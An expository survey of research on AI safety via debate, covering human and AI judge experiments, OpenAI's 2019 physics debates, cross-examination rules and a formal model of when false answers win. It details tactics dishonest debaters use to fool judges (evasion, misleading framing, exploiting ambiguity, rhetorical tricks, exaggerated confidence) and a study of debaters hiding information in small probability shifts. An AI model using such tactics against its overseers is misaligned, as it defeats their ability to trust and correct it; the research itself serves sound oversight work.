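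Other questions have no decisive line of argument, because the answer depends on many pieces of evidence taken together. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, much as Bob challenged Alice's count of the primes. This works perfectly when the pieces combine by something like addition, but often they don't. For example, a second witness adds a lot to a case if he saw the suspect independently, but almost nothing if he is only repeating what the first witness said. To decide how much he adds, a judge needs some grasp of probability. Harder questions may require ways of reasoning that nobody yet understands, and a debater would first have to convince the judge that they are sound.

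### The threshold of judging ability

The PSPACE theorem assumes little about the judge except that it gets each small check right. Irving and colleagues took the theorem to indicate that, for practical purposes, only the strength of the debaters limits what debate can do once the judge is above some threshold of ability, but they didn't know whether people are above it.

A judge below the threshold is dangerous when a debater misleads it, because training then rewards the debater for lying. If the debaters instead admit that they can't settle a question for this judge, the developers just don't get an answer.

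The 2018 paper proposes five remedies in case ordinary judges fall short. Developers could take a majority vote among several judges, or give more weight to the better ones. They could look for conditions and instructions under which people judge well, although the psychological research on this was mixed. For example, some studies found that time pressure affects belief bias and another did not. They could identify questions that people can't judge with confidence and treat those separately. Finally, people might get better with teaching or practice.

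Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias can give verdicts less biased than their own views. But if the judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed, the debaters learn to confirm it, and the verdicts get worse. Irving and Askell called the threshold of judge quality between these outcomes "only intuition" and warned that it might differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

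### The call for social scientists

In 2019, AI systems were far from able to debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers could then study how people judge debates without waiting for better machines, and social scientists could run the experiments without knowing machine learning.

They wanted questions with known answers, believable wrong answers and at least some facts the judge could check. They also didn't want the judge to be able to catch the dishonest debater by tone of voice or hesitation, because an AI system might not give those clues.

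Their most realistic proposal was to have two experts debate a question from their own field before a layperson. The field could be physics or law, but also football or local customs. The researchers tried this informally with a debate about whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The layperson believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

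Irving and Askell also suggested testing how a few steps of debate would affect hiring decisions subject to the kind of racial bias that Irving described in his podcast interview. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent about 5,000 résumés to employers under randomly chosen White- or African American-sounding names, and found that the name affected the chance of a reply.

Under Irving and Askell's strict standard, debate passes for a given task and judge only if the winning strategy is honest. It isn't enough for honest debaters to win most of the time, because the liars may lack practice. Experts in most fields have little experience of constructing a coherent false story. Irving and Askell therefore suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often, but they admitted that a better way of lying might still exist.

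Irving and Askell had some hope that good judges could be found or trained. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, year after year. Brief training in probability also improved the forecasts people made one or two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme would produce "superjudges", but didn't know whether a person who judges well in one field would also judge well in another.

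### Two studies in which debate did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. The stories came from QuALITY, the collection that Khan and colleagues later used. Experienced writers had prepared a short argument for each answer, with supporting excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose the answer they had argued for, and five times as much if that answer was wrong.

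Workers answered more accurately when they had the excerpts, but adding the arguments didn't help. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts as well, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

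One possible reason was that neither argument replied to the other. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time they used the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

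In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues also used QuALITY, and in their study debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Their judges could not see the story, so they depended on the debaters for evidence. In the 2022 studies, readers could search the story themselves, and the researchers gave them the useful excerpts even when they saw no arguments. The 2023 study also compared debate with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, which is easier to improve on than the well-chosen excerpts used for comparison in 2022.

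These results are therefore compatible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that, in studies that hide the story from the judge, some of debate's advantage comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

### Judges who start out wrong

Reading comprehension is a poor test of belief bias, since few people have strong opinions about a science fiction story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed a claim, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it or talked to one copy that argued for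 a randomly chosen answer, and then assessed it again. Both formats lasted three rounds, and in both the judge could ask questions and the models had scientific sources to cite.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues looked for people with mistaken beliefs about little-known technology. About half of their judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge chose again. The project involved 507 people, and each judged only one debate or consultancy.

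| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in every group, and the COVID sceptics gained as much as the others. This counts against the worst version of the worry, that no argument can move a judge who already believes the wrong thing. Among sceptics, however, debate's final advantage over consultancy, 4.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant.

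The COVID study is also a weaker test of belief bias than it seems. Sceptics started only about two points behind people with mainstream views, so their general outlook had little effect on how many of these claims they got wrong. The judges' confidence is more informative. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 62% of debates when their confidence was 40% or less, but in only 33% when it was above 70%. Consultancy changed the more confident judges' minds slightly more often, at 42%, though this difference could be due to chance.

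Debate was much better at protecting judges who were already right. Confident judges who began with the right answer abandoned it in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies. A lone consultant arguing for a wrong answer often talks people out of a correct belief, and an opponent helps them resist. Preventing that is useful, but Irving and colleagues were worried about judges who begin confident in the wrong answer.

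Carro and colleagues' result addresses that case more directly, because their judges started below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Their accuracy rose by a statistically significant 16 points, but only to 57.6%. The consultancy group started ten points higher than the debate group, which makes the two changes hard to compare. Few people care much about the history of supersonic flight, so these false beliefs were probably easier to give up than beliefs tied to politics or identity.

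Carro and colleagues also tried versions of several remedies from 2018. When they combined individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts met that standard.

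### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

The debaters in both studies had instructions to argue a side but none to exploit the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added such instructions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated 68 debates about four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the story had often believed guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, which was to place information early so that the judge would anchor on it, argue at greater length, use logical fallacies, or put its points in technical jargon. The other side's speeches were the same as in the version without tricks.

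Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four tricks seemed to help by similar amounts, but there were too few judges to confirm any one trick's effect. The tricks worked for both the honest and the dishonest side. In training, both sides would presumably learn them, which might cancel out some of the effect but would leave the judge with less to base a verdict on.

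The size of the effect depends partly on how Liu and colleagues chose their material. They tested each debate on six language models and kept it only if the trick swayed at least one model and backfired on none. The opponent also never adapted to the tricks. A trained opponent might call them out, which could help. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a trick voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

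Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each always had the same first speaker, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. Irving and colleagues had expected that speaking order might favor one side, and suggested having the debaters speak simultaneously or holding each debate twice with the order reversed. Carro and colleagues' debaters did speak simultaneously.

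The two accuracy figures average 52%, so people judged these debates little better than chance. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. Teaching judges what to look for might therefore help, but this is only a correlation, and the people who noticed the physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with.

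### Weak AI judges

If the threshold exists, researchers can look for it more easily with AI judges, because they can choose how capable the judge is. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges from the same model family. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree. The judge saw the whole problem and had to say whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also explained its solution to the judge without a critic.

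Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it raised judges' scores by 14 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. One of the gains shrank to 7 points when they gave the judge simpler instructions. Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference.

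In the successful pairings, unlike the failures, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it. Without a critic, for example, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%.

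In June 2026, the same researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge*. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight pairings, and they concluded that it helps when the judge is above a "capabilities threshold". This can't simply be a threshold of problem-solving ability, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the visual puzzles on its own but gained a great deal from debate as a judge. It needed the ability to check a specific objection, which is close to what the 2018 theorem requires of a judge.

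The threshold also varies with the subject, as Irving and Askell suspected it might. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it did no better with debate than with consultancy on programming, but on mathematics it scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. However, it scored 0.750 on mathematics when it saw only the solution, with no explanation and no critic. In this pairing, debate only avoided the drop in score that the proposer's one-sided explanation caused.

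Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. In the strongest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the gap, but the researchers suspected that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". A critic rewarded for winning could exploit that trust, as critics did in the training experiments with judge hacking. Here the critic had no reward for winning and could agree with the proposer. One commenter objected that this was not really adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed.

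It is also unclear whether AI judges are better or worse than people. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges did better than model judges under every protocol. But when Rahman and colleagues gave a model a human persona with matching beliefs about COVID-19, it reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Debate helped some models in Carro and colleagues' study and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so the larger ones had little to gain. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it. They had also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason to, so it may have had trouble reconciling the two instructions.

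### Long debates and unfamiliar concepts

None of these experiments resembles the dispute over Lemma 23.8. The statements in Carro and colleagues' debates totaled at most about 600 words, and the human judges in the other recent studies read at most three rounds. People can keep that much in mind, so the experiments don't show what happens when a judge can follow only a small part of a debate at a time.

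They also provide little evidence about concepts that the judge doesn't have. Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics, but as they point out, the questions required specialist facts rather than long chains of reasoning. Elasky and colleagues' problems did require such reasoning, but no human judges were used. Liu and colleagues' detective stories come closest to testing whether judges can weigh many pieces of evidence together, and people judged those debates badly. However, no group read the evidence without a debate, so the stories may simply have been hard.

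Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty wins against the best available liar, and by that standard the largest gap is in the debaters the studies used. In the human studies of 2025 and 2026, the debaters were existing models that followed written instructions, and none had trained against human judges. Liu and colleagues note that they didn't test whether a model would learn such tricks by itself. Carro and colleagues note that their results describe how judges do on average, not in the worst case. The writers in the 2022 studies had a financial reason to mislead and could see which of their arguments had worked, but they wrote only short arguments for readers who could look at the story.

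## What OpenAI found when people debated physics problems in 2019

OpenAI's human debates of 2019 came closer to testing honesty against the best available liar, because the dishonest debaters were people trying to beat the rules. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran the project. The judges knew less physics than the debaters, and the team rewrote the rules each time a dishonest tactic worked. Barnes and colleagues described the work in February 2020, and that December Barnes and Christiano listed the problems found by then and the rule they had adopted to counter each one.

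### Physics questions and a 90% target

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but they wanted questions about concepts that judges would find new and confusing.

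Good questions were hard to find. A question had to fool attentive judges but not the debaters, and it couldn't have a single argument that would end the debate at once. One question about slinkies failed because the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of the spring's behavior, even though videos showed it clearly. With other questions, the team discovered while preparing the dishonest case that it was quite reasonable.

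In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before seeing any argument, and their accuracy after a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, even after the team screened for able ones. The team then tried very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but they weren't reliable either.

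After that, the team stopped planning statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team also wanted participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. If a set of rules met these goals, the team would try to break it with harder questions, more debates and perhaps a cash reward for anyone who succeeded. They tested the rules mostly on themselves and their contractors, and neither write-up reports how often judges were right. The project is therefore good evidence about which tactics can work, but weaker evidence about how well the remedies stopped them.

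### Evasion

In theory, the honest debater wins by steering the debate towards the flaw in the other side's argument, as Bob did with Alice's count of the primes. In free-text debates this often failed. In one, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and added its own question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

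Daniel Filan, who interviewed Barnes for the podcast AXRP in 2021, asked whether a judge with better reading comprehension would see through this. She doubted it, because someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters do know which mistake is real, so she wanted rules that use their knowledge.

The team therefore divided the debate into rounds that narrow it down:

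1. Both sides write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each side raises objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each side accepts or contests the objections to its own argument. An accepted objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no contested objection is left, or the debate reaches its limit of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

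The judge then has only one narrow claim to settle. It was less clear how judges should treat objections that nobody contested. The team told them to assume that such an objection would probably have held up, but Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, even if it will probably fail. The honest debater may then accept a bad objection because the rest of its case is safer to argue.

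### Control of the framing

The dishonest side often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true but pointed to the wrong answer. If it did this well, the honest side spent its time attacking that account and never gave its own. In each round, both sides therefore had to present a case and attack the other's. They did this simultaneously, which also removed any advantage from speaking first or last.

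However, narrowing the debate doesn't help when every individual claim is true, because there is no false claim to narrow it down to. The December rules add to each round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. If the dishonest side's true claims don't support its answer, the honest side can make this question the subject of the next round.

Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, and instead asked which of two answers to a question was better. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as the philosophers' example "The king of France is bald", when France has no king. But Barnes told Filan that a debater could argue that an answer is better because choosing it would do some good in the world. Something similar happens in American student debating, where she recalled a team arguing that a vote for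 its side would make debating more fun and so benefit students. She thought that banning such appeals would also rule out questions about what someone should do.

### Endless repetition

In February 2020 the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection the next round would be about, to make the test as hard as possible for the honest side. Picking a debater at random to choose, which seems fairer, would let the dishonest side return to the same question every time its turn came, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could settle. Barnes worried about this as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

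Under the December rules, both sides say after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to pick the next topic. If only one is willing, it picks; if both are, one is chosen at random; if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, expose the mistake, and gain back more than it lost, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. The scheme depends on the honest side knowing where the mistake is, so it fails for arguments too large for either side to check.

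### Overstated probabilities

Honest debaters are often unsure, and they can lose for admitting it when the win goes to whoever had the better answer. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 98% likely, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim is true in 98 out of 100 such cases, and in those the dishonest debater wins because the higher figure looks better. Systems trained to win as often as possible would therefore learn to exaggerate their confidence.

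Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, a way of grading probabilities under which a debater can expect the best score by stating what it really believes. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to whatever turned out to be the case. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater beats the honest one by

ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.02.

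When the claim is false, the dishonest debater had given that outcome a probability of 0.0001, and the honest one had given it 0.02. The difference is now

ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ −5.30.

Over 100 debates, the dishonest side gains about 2 points from its 98 wins and loses about 10.6 from its two defeats. If training rewards the average score, the dishonest side no longer benefits from exaggerating.

Giving each claim a separate probability can also mislead the judge. Suppose the dishonest debater says that A and B are both true and together rule out the honest answer. The honest debater is confident that A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each a 50% probability would seem to allow a fair chance that both are true. The rules let the honest debater instead give A a 50% probability and say that B has no chance of being true if A is.

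### The iceberg with two displacements

Narrowing the debate to short claims made ambiguity a much bigger problem, because debaters can rarely define a physical concept in 250 characters for someone who doesn't know it. Barnes and colleagues' main example is a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over.

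In fact no water spills. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing the air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. But some of the space below the waterline that the air used to fill now contains ice. "The iceberg's displacement" can therefore mean two things:

| Meaning | Does the displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Space below the waterline filled by ice and air together | No | Yes |
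| Space below the waterline filled by ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |

The dishonest argument works only if both steps are true under the same meaning, and neither meaning makes both true. But the honest side can contest only one step at a time. If it denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest side says it meant the ice alone. If it denies that the increase makes water spill over, the dishonest side says it meant the ice and the air. Each defence is correct on its own, and the judge decides mainly on the last round, which covers only one of the two steps.

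The honest side can try to explain that the word had a different meaning in the previous round, but this didn't work reliably in practice. The explanation uses up much of the honest side's 250 characters, and the judge has to compare two rounds to follow it. The judge can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because with so little space the honest side is ambiguous too. Asking for a definition helps if there are only two possible meanings, but "displacement due to the iceberg" had more, including the amount of water the iceberg's weight pushes aside and even the air it displaces above the water. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to be much worse with less familiar concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy ones.

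### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes's first idea was to have debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. Barnes told Filan that Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that had no access to what happened later.

This became cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as erasing the questioned debater's memory of the debate so far and making it commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The judge doesn't see the questioning, so it takes none of their time. The questioner can ask the same thing perhaps ten times and quote the most useful answer.

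In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which step of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would defend that step. If it says only the ice, the honest side attacks the last step, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean that more water has to go elsewhere. If it says ice and air, the honest side attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy answers differently at different times, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction.

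The copy might also refuse to answer or say that neither meaning is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest side could then rephrase the question and, if necessary, show the judge that its opponent was being evasive. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

The OpenAI team reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and Barnes said in 2021 that the team thought changes to the rules had fixed the ambiguity problem. Evidence from outside OpenAI is scarce because most later experiments have used speeches without cross-examination.

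### From PSPACE to NEXP

The theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 covers problems in PSPACE. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is probably larger.

A map-colouring example shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a short formula determines which of a map's 2<sup>100</sup> countries share a border. Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. She can't show the judge her colouring because it would have 2<sup>100</sup> entries. Bob could pick two neighbours and ask for their colours, but in an ordinary debate Alice would give two different colours each time, even if no valid colouring exists.

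With cross-examination, Bob asks two copies of Alice, both saved at the start, about one country each. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so Alice must have chosen a whole colouring at the start to be sure their answers will differ. If no valid colouring exists, any colouring she chose gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob asks about that pair. If her copies make up their answers as they go, he asks several of them about one country until two contradict each other. In both cases, the judge has to read only two short answers.

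Bob has to know which pair of countries to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assumed he would, because the debaters are copies of the same model and so each knows everything the other knows. One commenter objected that each copy might focus on its own case and know little about the other's plans. Barnes answered in the interview with Filan that the debaters would share their activations (the model's internal calculations) as well as the model itself.

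In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) compared several alignment proposals by the hardest class of problems each could reach, and placed debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate. By his definition, a proposal reaches a class if a person who knew that the system was playing optimally could trust its answer, even if they couldn't check it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this result, like the PSPACE theorem, assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

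### Cross-examining people

Human debaters cannot be saved and copied like a model, so the OpenAI team devised two substitutes. In the first, the debaters told each other as fully as possible what they meant. If one later gave an answer that surprised the other, they returned to the point where the disputed term first appeared and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep sending the debate back.

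The second substitute used teams of two. One debater's partner, who had been out of the room, read the debate only up to the disputed statement and answered the question in the debater's place. In the February 2020 version, the challenger's partner saw both answers and had to guess which one came from the person who had been outside, and a correct guess won the debate. The team hadn't tested this yet, and a commenter quickly found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge straight away, whether or not the other side has been inconsistent. The December version drops the guess and only has the partner answer, which gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean.

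A partner is still not a copy, and two honest people may answer an obscure question differently. Debates between people can therefore show whether the idea is promising, but they can't fully test the rule as it would apply to models.

By the end of 2020, the team had also improved the judging. Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. Debaters who weren't sure what a problem meant could ask a third person, who never saw the debate.

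The team then looked for more skilled dishonest debaters. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. If the rules held up, the team would probably bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. By December, however, it had run into arguments too large for either side to check, and had no rule to fix the problem.

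### What counts as success

The 90% target follows from the theory. If the honest debater can always expose the flaw, they should win nearly every time, so a judge who is right 65% of the time suggests a problem with the rules. The target was also practical, because the team needed only a few failed debates to see that it should change the rules.

In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 comparison of debate and consultancy, argued that researchers should test whether debate works by comparing it with a baseline. He used consultancy, which stands in for the common practice of training models on human approval. This comparison is sensible for a developer, who has to choose among the available methods and would gain from a better one even if it is far from perfect. Michael also had a more demanding long-term aim, which was to find out whether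 a method can raise non-experts to the level of experts.

Most later studies report gains over a baseline. Arnesen and colleagues found a gain of four percentage points and said it was the first time that training models to debate had significantly raised a judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a set-up that had no critic.

Whether a study counts as a success can depend on the standard used. Carro and colleagues found a gain for human judges with a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a change at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if debate made no difference. That meets the usual statistical standard, but it falls far short of OpenAI's target because more than four in ten judges still chose the wrong statement. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates came much closer, with 88% accuracy, though their main disadvantage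 was that they couldn't read the story.

In 2025, Barnes still wanted experiments to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, using informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments. She objected that looking for statistically significant differences takes so many judgements that each one has to be cheap and shallow. For example, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a study needs about 1,250 judgements in each of two groups to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, and few researchers could pay for 2,500 judgements that take an hour each. Detecting a rise from 70% to 90% takes only about 60 per group.

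A high accuracy target also needs a baseline, because judges can score above 90% without any debate if the questions are easy. OpenAI therefore chose questions that attentive judges often got wrong.

Even 90% average accuracy falls short of Irving and Askell's strict standard, because a tactic that nobody had tried, but that training would find, might still fool judges most of the time. This is a good reason for the team's practice of attacking its own rules. A modest gain over consultancy gives even less assurance that judges would resist such a tactic.

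Both standards count correct verdicts, but Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with a correct answer and still choose which true claims to make, and how to frame them, for a purpose of its own. They study a formal version of debate with cross-examination in which one debater estimates a probability at every step and the judge overlooks small errors. The debater can adjust each estimate slightly up or down to convey something unrelated to the question. Each adjustment is too small to change the verdict, but the amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner look for small errors that persist over several rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

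## A formal model of debates in which the false answer wins

The OpenAI team found dishonest tactics by testing them on judges. Kovařík and Carey looked for them mathematically, in a paper first posted in November 2019 and revised in March 2021. They built a model in which both debaters play perfectly and the judge never miscalculates a probability, and worked out for which questions the false answer still wins.

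### Debates as games

The general framework starts from a set of possible worlds. One is drawn at random from a known probability distribution, and both debaters see which. They hear the question, choose their answers at the same time, and take turns making arguments until a stopping rule ends the debate. The judge can then run one experiment, such as comparing two restaurants' menus, before dividing the reward between the debaters. The debate's outcome is the answer given by the debater with the larger reward.

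The designer of a debate can choose the question, the permitted answers, the debaters' language, the stopping rule and how rewards depend on what was said, but not the possible worlds or what is true in them. To compare designs, Kovařík and Carey measure the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, the one that wins when both debaters play as well as possible. They call a debate ε-truth-promoting if the winning answer is within ε of the truth in every possible world and at every Nash equilibrium. A weaker version averages the error over the worlds.

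Most debate experiments measure how often judges were right with particular debaters. The model's measure depends only on the outcome when both debaters use their best strategies, so it is closer to the strict standard that Irving and Askell set in 2019.

### Debaters who can only reveal facts

The general framework is too broad to calculate much with, so Kovařík and Carey studied a simple case called feature debate, which they based on the MNIST experiment. A world is an infinite list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some quantity *f*, also between 0 and 1, that depends on these features. In each argument, a debater reveals one new feature. The debate ends after each debater has made *N* arguments, which is as many as the judge has patience for.

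Debaters in this model never lie about a fact. The judge can check one fact per debate, so a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge punishes it. A debater can therefore mislead the judge only by choosing which facts to reveal.

The judge starts with the correct probability for every fact, updates on the revealed ones, and calculates the expected value of *f*. If this estimate is *e* and the debaters answered *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the first debater's reward is

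|*e* − *a*<sub>2</sub>| − |*e* − *a*<sub>1</sub>|,

and the second debater's reward is the same number with the opposite sign. A debater therefore wants an answer close to where the judge will end up, which may be far from the truth.

The debater who gave the higher answer tries to push the estimate up, and the other tries to push it down. The result can depend on who speaks first, so perfect play has two possible final estimates. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between these two estimates, inclusive. In the worst case, the debate's error is the distance from the truth to the farther estimate.

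### Eight ones out of ten

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts are recorded as one for yes and zero for no, and the question is what share are ones. Eight are, so the true share is 0.8. The judge thinks each fact is equally likely to be a one or a zero, and each debater can reveal two facts.

Alice, who argues for a high share, reveals two ones. Bob, who argues for a low share, reveals the two zeros. The judge has seen two ones among four facts and expects three more among the six unseen facts, which makes five out of ten. The estimate is 0.5 whoever speaks first, so the only optimal answer is 0.5, which is 0.3 below the true share of 0.8. If Alice had answered truthfully with 0.8 and Bob had answered 0.5, she would have lost with a reward of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, even though every statement in the debate was true.

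A longer debate improves the estimate, but slowly. Bob runs out of zeros after his second turn and has to fill the rest with irrelevant facts, while Alice keeps revealing ones. With four facts each, the estimate reaches 0.6. It reaches 0.8 only when Alice has enough turns to reveal all eight ones.

Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate gives the true answer if the answer depends on at most *N* facts, where *N* is the number each debater can reveal. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts alone. They also prove that no higher limit works for all questions. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 facts, the error can be as large as possible, and for some questions it averages 0.5.

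### Odd or even

The average error of 0.5 comes from questions such as whether the number of ones among ten facts is odd, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. If the judge thinks each fact is equally likely to be a one or a zero, the judge's estimate stays at 0.5 until the judge has seen all ten, because even after nine, the last fact is equally likely to change the answer or leave it the same.

Suppose the number is odd, Alice says so, and Bob answers 0.5. Bob wins if the judge learns nothing about whether the number is odd, and he can ensure this by not revealing any of the ten facts. Alice then needs ten turns to reveal them all, but in a debate of eighteen arguments she gets only nine. Bob can therefore win by confusing the judge, and the only optimal answer is "50%", even though the question has a definite yes or no answer.

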